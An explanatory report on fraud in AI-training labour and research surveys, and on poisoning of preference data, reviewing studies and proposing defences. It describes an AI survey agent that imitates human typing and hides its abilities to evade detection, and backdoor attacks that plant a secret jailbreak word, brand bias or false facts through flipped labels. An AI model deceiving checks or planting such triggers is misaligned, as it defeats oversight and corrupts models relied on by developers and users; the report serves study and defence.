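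Another reporter advertised for workers, offering them 40% of an account's earnings. Six people from Kenya replied, and all said they could get around location checks with residential proxies. One was already working on a Canadian account whose owner let him keep half. Another seller had advertised an account that paid $35 an hour. On a 40% split, the worker would get $14 an hour and the owner $21.

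Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters asked about them. The large AI training companies ban the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards against it.

All this is good evidence that the trade exists, but it doesn't show how many of the accounts work. Sellers exaggerate, and some are thieves. Bartolome paid $100 for an account and never got it, because the seller kept asking for more. Outlier also catches some of the accounts. A man who said he managed a team of Kenyan workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he couldn't work out. His complaint is the best hint of how large one operation can be, though it rests on his word alone.

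AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. The company did not answer directly, but said that "every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work" and that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection. Like a personhood credential, an account verified before the work starts can still be rented to someone else.

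Location rules probably encourage the trade in rented accounts as well as restrict it. Techsoma, an African technology site, reports that the most valuable platforms shut out workers in Nigeria, and that this has helped create a black market. Some of the people using rented accounts may therefore be good raters, but their work can still do harm. A laboratory that pays for the preferences of people in Spain and gets those of people in Kenya will draw the wrong conclusions about Spain, however carefully the raters judged.

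### Spam in training projects

The best-known case of bad work inside a training project comes from Scale AI. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply experts to train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism's summary of the documents, contributors flooded the programme with spam for 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents describe this spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". In many cases Scale AI still paid the people who sent it.

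If contractors were paid for spam, then spamming was worth their effort. The spam may not have reached Google, though, since a vendor can pay a contractor and throw the work away.

Another leak shows Scale AI trying to identify which workers were cheating. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found dozens of project files the company had left open to anyone with the link. They included lists of "cheating taskers" and of workers the company had "mistakenly banned".

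Evidence about other vendors is thinner. The vendor Appen hired workers in Brazil to moderate content for Meta, and a reporter writing for Tech Policy Press found that they often used ChatGPT to classify the content. The reporter blames pressure and poor guidelines rather than greed. Appen and Meta declined to answer questions about how they trained and paid these workers.

### The supposed bots on Mechanical Turk

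Nobody has published a measured fraud rate for a large AI training platform, so the best numbers come from research surveys. Scientists recruit paid respondents for these surveys on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Prolific and CloudResearch, and have argued for years about who the respondents really are.

In *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, Moss dates the alarm about survey fraud to a 2018 "bot scare" on MTurk, when researchers noticed a flood of nonsensical answers. Bad answers can do harm. A 2020 study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention claimed that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but attempts to replicate it found serious problems with the data, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

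The same article describes how CloudResearch's cofounder Leib Litman and his colleagues tested the bot theory between 2018 and 2023. They showed pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, to MTurk workers with a record of bad data. Of these workers, 96% used the Indian names. Their other answers also followed human patterns. They said yes more often than no, as people do when they hope to qualify for more surveys, and they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. When the team invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, people turned up, many of whom spoke little English. The team also found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale.

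So the supposed bots were mostly people hiding their location, which also explains how many accounts can belong to real people and still give worthless answers. Litman's company sells fraud detection, but the results of the picture test and the interviews are hard to explain any other way.

Chatbots then gave these workers an easy way to write fluent English. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of a few dozen MTurk workers had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. The task was long, dull and well suited to a chatbot, so the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that a later study by Veselovsky and colleagues found that up to 24% of workers used a language model even when asked not to.

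### What an AI agent can do in a survey

An AI agent can take a whole survey alone, whereas a worker who asks a chatbot for help still has to sit at the keyboard. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built such an agent to see how well it would do.

The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a single prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the software gave it a random age, sex, education, income and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. It paused as long as a person would need to read the question, moved the mouse like a person and typed one key at a time, with typos. Westwood tested it on 20 attention checks from published papers, 300 times each. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

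Some researchers try to catch AI systems with "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a machine and nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent also hid its ability to do these tasks, declining them 97.7% of the time.

Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 agents posing as respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. As with AI rankings, very few false answers can change a close result.

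These tests did not involve getting an agent onto a platform. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey from a supplied link is very different for an agent from opening an account, building up a history and continuing to get paid. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can test the agent against a platform's real defences. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, which gives them a reason to play down the threat, but the distinction is sound, and Litman made it too.

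A similar dispute arose over online laboratory-style experiments. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have produced the odd response times in one of their Prolific datasets. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov's reanalysis of the data, showed that people in an offline study produced similar patterns, so the response times were not good evidence of bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this but posted videos showing that AI agents could complete three typical experiments.

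### How often researchers find agents

Two large studies from 2026 looked for AI agents on working platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk respondents as agents, and at most 1% on each of the other platforms.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* (2026) reports that, in a pilot test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 people, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%. Prolific paid for the study and made the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. The flagged responses may not have come from modern agents, because they showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots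 that Gordon's team tried on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon thinks most came from the crude scripts that have been a problem on MTurk for years.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published the tests they used in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, which makes their numbers easier to judge. They put 12 checks for AI in one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several kinds of agent and to respondents from seven platforms. They kept the five checks that people rarely failed but simple agents often failed: typing patterns, a set of reverse shibboleths, two instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and Google's reCAPTCHA v3.

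| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing check | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |
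| Commercial agents with a simple prompt | – | 100% | 100% |

The last column is not the share of agents, because a person who looks up an answer or pastes text can also fail. The people tested in person had less chance to do either, since a researcher was beside them. The samples are also small. Nine of the 76 Cint respondents failed, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 6% to 21%.

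Zhang and colleagues' figure of 41% for MTurk is far above the 11% to 16% in Gordon's study. This is probably because Zhang's checks also detect pasting and because Gordon recruited workers with high approval ratings. MTurk came last by a wide margin in both studies. Amazon has since closed MTurk to new customers, from the end of July 2026.

To test whether better agents could have gone undetected on the other platforms, Zhang and colleagues gave commercial agents a strengthened version of Westwood's prompt. Every run without human help failed at least one check. Six agents built by outside experts who hadn't seen the survey also failed. But an expert who knew all the checks and could practise on the survey built an agent that always avoided detection, though the expert did not try to beat reCAPTCHA. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a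 survey that paid $1.

Running the agent for a dollar would lose money, but AI training work can pay much more. At $35 an hour, 22.5 minutes of work earns about $13, so an agent with the same running costs would make a profit if the vendor paid by the hour. The low rates on survey platforms are therefore only partly reassuring for companies that buy expert feedback.

A survey that anyone can open without an account is at much greater risk. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an open survey that collected 32 responses in three weeks in September 2025. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them.

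### Workers who ask a chatbot for help

Chatbot help is more common than full automation, but estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found no agents, but chatbot use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed themselves. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* mentions a Prolific pilot in which 45% copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting isn't proof of cheating, since people also do it to translate a word or save a draft.

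All of these rely on indirect signs, but Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed the behaviour directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and Prolific records, and matched the two by time. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to each answer. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on a sample of 100.

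Of 712,930 submissions, 7,100 (1.0%) involved help from ChatGPT. The share did not rise over more than three years. 68% of the workers had used it on at least one study, but 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.4%.

The 1% rate covers all kinds of study, including many that take only a few clicks, so it doesn't contradict higher rates on long writing tasks. It could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services that the study couldn't track, or too high, because they all regularly used ChatGPT.

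Self-reports give a much lower figure for how many workers have ever used AI on a study. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% admitted it when asked directly, and an anonymous method put the share at 14%. But 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all workers would have used it on a study. Experience may explain part of the gap, since the 408 had completed about 1,750 submissions each, but a buyer shouldn't rely on raters to report their own chatbot use.

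For a company that buys preference data, what the workers used ChatGPT for matters more than how much they used it. Choosing the better of two chatbot replies is a subjective judgment with a fixed set of answers. More than half of the assisted submissions contained AI content for a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, and about half involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers.

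Researchers almost never refused to pay. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. In all 60 cases where Sehgal and colleagues could see that the study had banned AI and that the researcher had made a decision on payment, the worker was paid.

### Questions with known answers

Most vendors mix in comparisons whose answers they already know, such as one between a correct solution and a wrong one. This works well against people who click at random. If a rater must get at least 8 of 10 such questions right, someone guessing between two options passes 5.5% of the time. Requiring at least 16 of 20 lowers the chance to 0.6%.

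Attention checks work badly against chatbots. Westwood's agent passed nearly all of them, and a current model will usually spot a wrong solution faster than a tired person. Questions that use something software reads and people don't, like Zhang and colleagues' transparent text, still catch simple agents, but only until cheats learn about them. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to vary their checks.

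Someone with many accounts can also learn the answers to test questions. If the vendor has 100 questions and shows each account a random 10, an operator with 40 accounts will have seen about 98 of them. The vendor needs a large pool of questions and has to retire them quickly.

Good raters sometimes fail these tests too. A careful rater who gets 90% of the test questions right will score below 8 out of 10 about 7% of the time. If the vendor repeats the test every month and bans anyone who fails once, it will ban 58% of such raters within a year. If it instead added up each rater's results over several months, it would catch the random clickers just as surely and ban far fewer honest people.

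### When agreement points at the wrong people

Vendors often give the same comparison to several raters and treat those who agree with the others as reliable. This assumes that the raters are separate people. Suppose an honest rater picks the better of two answers 75% of the time. If three honest raters vote on each comparison, the majority is right 84% of the time. But suppose two of the three accounts belong to one operator, who flips a coin and enters the result twice. Those two accounts always form the majority, so the majority is right only 50% of the time. The honest rater disagrees with them on half of the comparisons and therefore appears to be the least reliable of the three.

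The table shows what happens in a pool of 100 accounts when the vendor gives each comparison to three randomly chosen accounts. The operator flips one coin per comparison and uses the result for all of its accounts.

| Accounts with one operator | Average agreement, operator's accounts | Average agreement, honest raters | Comparisons the operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 61.2% | 2.6% |
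| 20 | 59.6% | 60.0% | 10.1% |
| 30 | 64.6% | 58.7% | 21.3% |

With 10 accounts, the vendor can still identify the cheat from agreement rates. With 20, the vendor can't tell the two groups apart, and with 30 it would reward the operator and dismiss honest people. An operator who takes answers from a chatbot does even better. If the chatbot is also right 75% of the time, any number of accounts above one gives the operator an advantage. Ten accounts, for example, would average 65.9% agreement, compared with 62.5% for honest raters.

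The vendor can look for pairs of accounts that agree too often. Two honest raters should agree on about 31 of 50 shared comparisons, and the chance that they match on all 50 is about 6 in 100 billion. This only works on close comparisons. If the questions are so easy that everyone gets 95% right, about 0.7% of honest pairs will match on all 50, which is about 34 pairs in a pool of 100 people. Two people who independently consult the same chatbot will also match, so a close match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the accounts share an owner.

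A laboratory can also have its own staff judge 100 of the comparisons. If the staff are right 90% of the time, an honest rater should agree with them on about 70, and someone answering at random on about 50, no matter how many accounts that person has. An operator who uses a good chatbot to answer would still pass, because this checks the quality of the answers and not who gave them.

### Typing and pointer records

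Recording keystrokes and mouse movements is now the most useful single check for agents. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the typing check alone flagged every commercial agent given a simple prompt and none of the 211 people. It flags typing that is too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting, while allowing for autocomplete.

The typing check works less well when a person and an agent work together. With a person helping, the ChatGPT Atlas agent failed it in 63% of runs, and the custom agent that practised on the survey never failed it. Westwood's agent also imitates typing and mouse movements, but without its code nobody can tell how well the imitation would avoid detection.

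CloudResearch compares each respondent's movements with a record of more than 200 million others. In July 2026, *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026) announced a public contest to test such systems. Researchers at MIT are to mix 500 people with 500 runs of each attacking agent, keep secret which are which, and score each detector on both the agents it catches and the people it wrongly flags. Paris works with CloudResearch, which sells detection, but a blind test by outsiders is much better evidence than a vendor's own accuracy figure. Buyers of AI training data could ask their vendors for the same kind of test.

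Preference data is harder to check because clicking "A" or "B" leaves no typing to examine. Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's optional detector for chatbot answers covers only open questions. A vendor could ask raters to type a one-sentence reason for some of their choices. This takes extra time, but it produces a typing record and makes it harder to judge without reading. Blocking copy and paste takes less time but achieves less. Xu and Malkin found that such measures reduced chatbot use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

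Reading raters' written reasons cannot replace other checks for AI use. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people correctly recognised AI-written text only 40% of the time.

### Interviews and documents

Litman's team settled the argument about bots by talking to the respondents. A short video call shows whether a rater is a real person, speaks the language and knows the subject. If 10% of a pool's accounts are controlled by people who shouldn't have them, calling 30 randomly chosen raters gives a 96% chance of reaching at least one of those people.

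The owner of a rented account can take a verification call and then hand the account back to the renter. A better check is to call with little warning and ask the rater to explain a judgement they made that morning, or to do the next few tasks on screen, which will be difficult for an owner who takes half the pay but does none of the work.

Document checks make it harder to invent people. Verasight, a survey company, says it requires a phone number with a major US carrier, matches people with public records such as the voter file, and checks that their location, age and family details stay consistent between surveys. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 8.6% of Verasight's respondents still failed at least one AI check.

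Identity documents don't stop people from renting out their accounts, so a vendor can also repeat a face check at the start of each session. Payment records help too, because an operator with 40 accounts has to collect the money from all of them. Several accounts paid through one wallet are worth investigating, although a married couple may share a bank account. Shared locations are another warning sign. In the keystroke study of 928 people, those who had pasted or outsourced their answers were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant.

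Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies, because a few workers account for most of the chatbot use. A vendor can start with cheap checks on everyone and save interviews for accounts that several checks flag.

### Wrongful bans and unpaid work

All of these checks sometimes flag honest workers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 raters are cheating, and that a set of checks catches 90% of them and has the 2.4% false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in person. The vendor would flag 45 cheats and about 23 honest people, so about a third of the people flagged would be innocent. The false-alarm rate is probably higher for people who type with a disability aid, dictate their answers or use a translator.

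A good rater who is wrongly banned may lose a main source of income and the pay for work already done, while the vendor loses little because other raters are waiting. Scale AI's list of people it had "mistakenly banned" at least shows that it found some of its own errors. Many workers have accused the company of wage theft, according to Futurism. People who trained AI systems for Uber have complained too, saying they were dismissed without explanation, according to *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026).

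Secrecy makes this worse, because a wrongly banned person who gets no explanation can't contest the ban. Vendors do have a good reason to hide how their checks work, since the Kenyan team leader with 40 blocked accounts was trying to find out. But a vendor can tell people what kind of problem it found, such as "your answers closely match another account's", without giving the threshold. It can also offer a live interview as an appeal, which an honest rater can pass easily.

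Deciding whether to pay flagged raters is harder. If vendors always pay, cheaters lose no money, as with the 60 workers who broke a ban on AI and were still paid. If vendors withhold pay whenever a test flags someone, they take wages from honest people and have a financial reason to flag more of them. A fair compromise is to stop giving a flagged rater new tasks, leave the disputed answers out of the dataset, and pay for the finished work unless a person has reviewed the case and found at least two independent kinds of evidence. In the example with 1,000 raters, if each flagged person is owed $200, paying all of those flagged would cost $13,600, of which $4,600 would go to honest people. The laboratory could cover this in its contract with the vendor, so that the vendor doesn't save money by banning people.

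## Protecting preference data from coordinated false labels

Identity checks and interviews will miss some cheats, so a developer also needs to know how much harm false labels do once they are in the data. That depends mostly on whether the labels are biased in the same direction. A few raters who all favour the same kind of answer may teach a chatbot to give it, whereas a rater who clicks at random mostly wastes the developer's money.

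### How a false label reaches a chatbot

A rater creates a false label by marking the worse of two answers as the better one. Many developers train a reward model on raters' labels, and a false label makes it score answers like the worse one slightly higher. The reward model then scores the new answers that the chatbot writes during its own training, so the false label matters only if it leads the reward model to misjudge those answers too.

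Other developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, DPO calculates

m = β × [ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the chatbot would write an answer, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. Training increases m, so the chatbot becomes more likely to write the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A false label swaps the two answers, so training makes the worse answer more likely relative to the better one.

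### Why coordinated labels do more damage than careless ones

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 2,000 of them about medicines, and honest raters pick the safer answer in 90% of those 2,000. If careless raters click at random on 1,000 comparisons spread over the whole dataset, only about 20 of those will be about medicines, and the safer answer still wins 89.6% of the time. If a coordinated group instead uses 1,000 labels to choose the riskier answer about medicines every time, the safer answer wins only 45% of the time, even though both groups supplied just 1% of the labels. Random labels weaken a preference without reversing it, so the safer answer would still win 70% of the time if the careless raters had labeled only comparisons about medicines.

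Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how far false labels can add up in a simplified form of DPO, in which a model rates an answer by a weighted sum of its features. In this setting, flipping a label always gives the training the same push, whatever the model has learned so far. The combined push of K flipped labels can't exceed

B × √(K + μK(K − 1))

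B is the strongest push from any one label, and μ is the highest similarity between the directions of any two pushes. The combined push of 1,000 flipped labels is at most 32 times B if μ is 0, 318 times B if μ is 0.1, and 1,000 times B if μ is 1.

No attack can succeed if it needs a stronger push than this, so the formula can prove that a dataset is safe from attacks of a given size. But one pair of nearly identical comparisons is enough to bring μ close to 1, so the formula will rarely prove much about a real dataset.

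In one test, Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 7 of 50 comparisons and steered a small model almost exactly to the attacker's target. They had built the target so that seven flips would reach it, and the attacker could see all the data. The test shows that their method finds the right labels to flip, but not that seven would be enough in practice.

### Early experiments: a secret word, longer answers and brand names

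*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a rater who both writes prompts and judges the answers. The rater adds a secret word to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. The aim is a chatbot that behaves safely until someone uses the word.

They altered part of a set of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer when the secret word was present. When trained on unaltered data, it did so 73.3% of the time.

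| Share altered | Chosen at random | Most harmful conversations | One topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more than half the time. Choosing the conversations carefully helped the attacker when 3% of the comparisons were altered, but not when 0.5% were.

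The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt. For both model sizes, the secret word worked reliably only when the attacker altered about 5% of the data. An attack at 3% worked if the developer trained the chatbot for twice as long or if the attacker concentrated on one topic, but the single-topic attack had little effect on harmful requests about other topics. Rando and Tramèr suggest that this kind of training tolerates false labels because honest raters already disagree a lot. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot.

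An attack can also work without a secret word. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. They flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, always in favour of the longer answer. The average answer grew from 63 to 74 tokens when they chose the pairs at random, and to 86 when they chose pairs that differed greatly in length but little in safety.

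The careful selection also made the attack harder to notice, because the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to only 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the random flips. Choosing labels this well requires access to the whole dataset, and an ordinary rater sees only their own tasks. But a rater could follow a crude rule such as "always prefer the longer answer". When the researchers selected for length without considering safety, answers grew to 116 tokens and 16.7% were harmful, so a crude attack may work better but be easier to spot.

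In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make an 11-billion-parameter language model praise or criticise a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to a Reddit dataset and 2,000 (4.6%) to an Anthropic one. The developer in their experiment first trained the language model to imitate preferred answers. The language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the developer trained the language model on the chosen answers. The developer repeated this process three times.

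The researchers tested six targets, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of answers mentioned the target in the intended way and that share was rising. This happened in 18 of 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even where the target was irrelevant. Getting the model to criticize a target was harder. The added comparisons included answers that the researchers had another AI model write. Someone who can only click "A" or "B" could not add such answers, so the attack is mainly a danger for developers who use public datasets or ask raters to write answers.

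### Newer experiments on more and larger models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison, and tested DPO on 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. One attack edited the preferred answers in 3% of a dataset to mention a brand or political topic. The other swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of a dataset to make the model worse at one quality, such as helpfulness. Both attacks were meant to take effect only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

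The table shows results for the Qwen 2.5 family. The last column shows how far an automatic judge's score fell, averaged over four qualities. For comparison, normal answers from two of the other models scored about 63 for helpfulness.

| Model size (parameters) | Rise in answers with the planted name | Fall in quality after swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8 percentage points | 16 points |
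| 1.5 billion | 29 | 23 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 31 | 28 |
| 14 billion | 78 | 31 |
| 32 billion | 54 | 33 |

Fu and colleagues describe the influence of model size as mixed, and conclude that size doesn't reliably protect a model. Results were mixed for planted names, with the larger model in the Llama 2 family, for example, much harder to influence (12 points against 67). But swapped labels did more damage to the larger models in all six families that had more than one size, which may be because larger models had more quality to lose. Label swapping is the more relevant attack for a developer worried about raters, because it doesn't require writing answers.

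Their formula suggests that a tiny share of altered data has little effect and that the effect then grows very quickly, although they conclude that even a tiny share can change a model dramatically. For one brand name and Llama 3 8B, the formula predicts that the name appears in 0.06% of answers with no altered data, 0.25% when 1% of the data is altered, 4.5% at 3%, and 79% at 5%. The formula is only a rough guide. For Qwen 1.5 14B, it predicts about 6% of answers when 3% of the data is altered, while the measured rise was 65 percentage points.

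*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that altering 10% of the comparisons used in DPO training made two models assign higher probabilities to answers hostile to AI whenever the subject came up. This shift carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote, so a developer who tests only which of two answers a model rates as more probable may overestimate the damage.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they leave open how the strongest current models would respond.

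### Feedback from ordinary users

Paid raters need an account that a vendor has approved, but anyone with a free chatbot account may be able to click thumbs-up and thumbs-down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such users could teach a model false facts. They can't write the chatbot's answers, but they can ask questions that sometimes lead it to answer falsely, then upvote the false answer and downvote the true one.

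The main experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 pieces of feedback, of which 200 were malicious. Training used KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

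The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. Across datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 pieces of feedback, the model went back to its old answers about the animal and the news even when 40% of the feedback was malicious. With 5,000 malicious items out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after only 200 malicious items. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when it strengthens something the model already does than when it has to override the model's existing knowledge.

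The paper also describes its results with DPO as comparable to those with KTO, but the DPO numbers are much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers. The training method therefore seems to matter a lot.

Adding honest feedback didn't help much. With 100 malicious items among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, which suggests that the number of malicious items matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion after finding that showing the model the same altered data twice worked less well than altering a larger share. The results may differ because ordinary users rarely give feedback about a particular false news story, so their clicks don't contradict it, however many there are.

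Commercial chatbots may have defences that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test. They tried only the first step of the attack on a leading model, GPT-5, which produced the unwanted answers 43% of the time when prompted to choose between two answers. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would have trained on the resulting clicks, or what effect the training would have had.

None of these studies documents a real case in which coordinated labels changed a released chatbot. Scale AI's project for Google did receive spam, but the leaked documents describe bad work rather than a coordinated effort to change a model's behaviour. Hillel and colleagues also point to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The incident shows a risk of training on what users like, but OpenAI did not describe it as an attack.

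### From shares of data to numbers of accounts

The shares of altered labels in these experiments are easier to judge as numbers of accounts. Altering 1% of 100,000 comparisons takes 1,000 labels, which could come from 10 accounts with 100 labels each or 100 accounts with 10 each. The table converts the shares in the experiments to accounts in the same way.

| Experiment | Altered items | Accounts at 100 each | Accounts at 10 each |
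|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 212 | 3 | 22 |
| Rando and Tramèr, finished chatbot | about 2,130 | 22 | 213 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | 3,500 | 35 | 350 |
| Wang and colleagues | about 16,500 | 165 | 1,650 |
| Hillel and colleagues, 10% malicious | 200 | 2 | 20 |

In a small paid pool, a dishonest rater may not need extra accounts. Each of Anthropic's 143 raters supplied an average of 0.7% of the data, more than the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model. Seven or eight of them working together would have supplied the 5% needed to corrupt the finished chatbot.

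These figures are for labels that reach the training data. If a developer trains on a random tenth of the clicks it receives, an attacker must submit ten times as many.

### Limits, records and overlapping work

**A cap on labels per rater** forces an attacker to use more accounts, but the developer also has to find more people. With a cap of 100, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons needs at least 1,000 raters, and a developer who hires in a hurry may let in more cheats. A cap within each topic requires fewer extra raters and addresses the more dangerous case, an attack focused on one topic. In the example about medicines, a limit of 20 medicine comparisons per rater would force the group to use 50 accounts to place its 1,000 labels, while honest raters could keep labeling other topics. For product feedback, the developer can count only the first few clicks per account on each topic, without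 telling users the limit.

**A record of who labelled what** lets the developer remove a group's labels after discovering the fraud. Before training the chatbot, the developer can also use the record to train a small reward model twice, with and without the labels from a group of linked accounts, and compare the two versions' scores on the same answers. If leaving out 1% of the data greatly lowers the scores of answers that favour one brand, someone should read those labels before the chatbot's training starts. For product feedback, the record also links people's private conversations to their accounts, so the developer should keep it separate from the training data and delete it after a fixed time.

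**Overlapping assignments**, in which three raters judge each comparison and the majority decides, protect the data only where honest raters agree. The table shows how much the share of wrong labels rises, in percentage points, if 5% of raters always choose the worse answer.

| How often an honest rater is right | Added errors, one rater | Added errors, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 points | 0.7 points |
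| 95% | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 3.8 | 4.4 |

When honest raters are right only 75% of the time, cheats add slightly more errors under majority voting than with a single rater, because honest raters often disagree and one false label then decides the vote. The majority is still right more often than a single rater, but it costs the developer three times as much. Developers would do better to pay for three raters on subjects where a wrong answer is both dangerous and fairly clear, such as medicines or computer security, and use single raters for matters of taste.

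The developer can also have different people write the prompts and judge the answers. Rando and Tramèr mention this option and note that Anthropic had one person do both. If a group controls 5% of the raters and the developer assigns each prompt to a random judge, the group judges only about 5% of its own prompts. An attack that would have altered 5% of the data then alters about 0.25%. Separating the tasks takes almost no extra resources, although the judges need enough context to understand prompts they didn't write.

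### Training methods that resist false labels

Some methods are meant to limit the damage from false labels without identifying who supplied them. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that were hardest for the model to learn. This shortened the attacked model's answers from 86 to 77 tokens but raised the share of harmful ones from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because it also removed honest labels on difficult safety questions.

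Methods designed for random mistakes don't help much either. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy labels, against an attack that swapped labels, and it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another variant, IPO, reduced it to 22.7, but the attack also changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts more.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) take a newer approach that plans for the worst case. They remove the comparisons where flipping the label would have the largest effect, whether or not anyone flipped it. In their simplified form of DPO, these are the comparisons whose two answers differ most. A gentler version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

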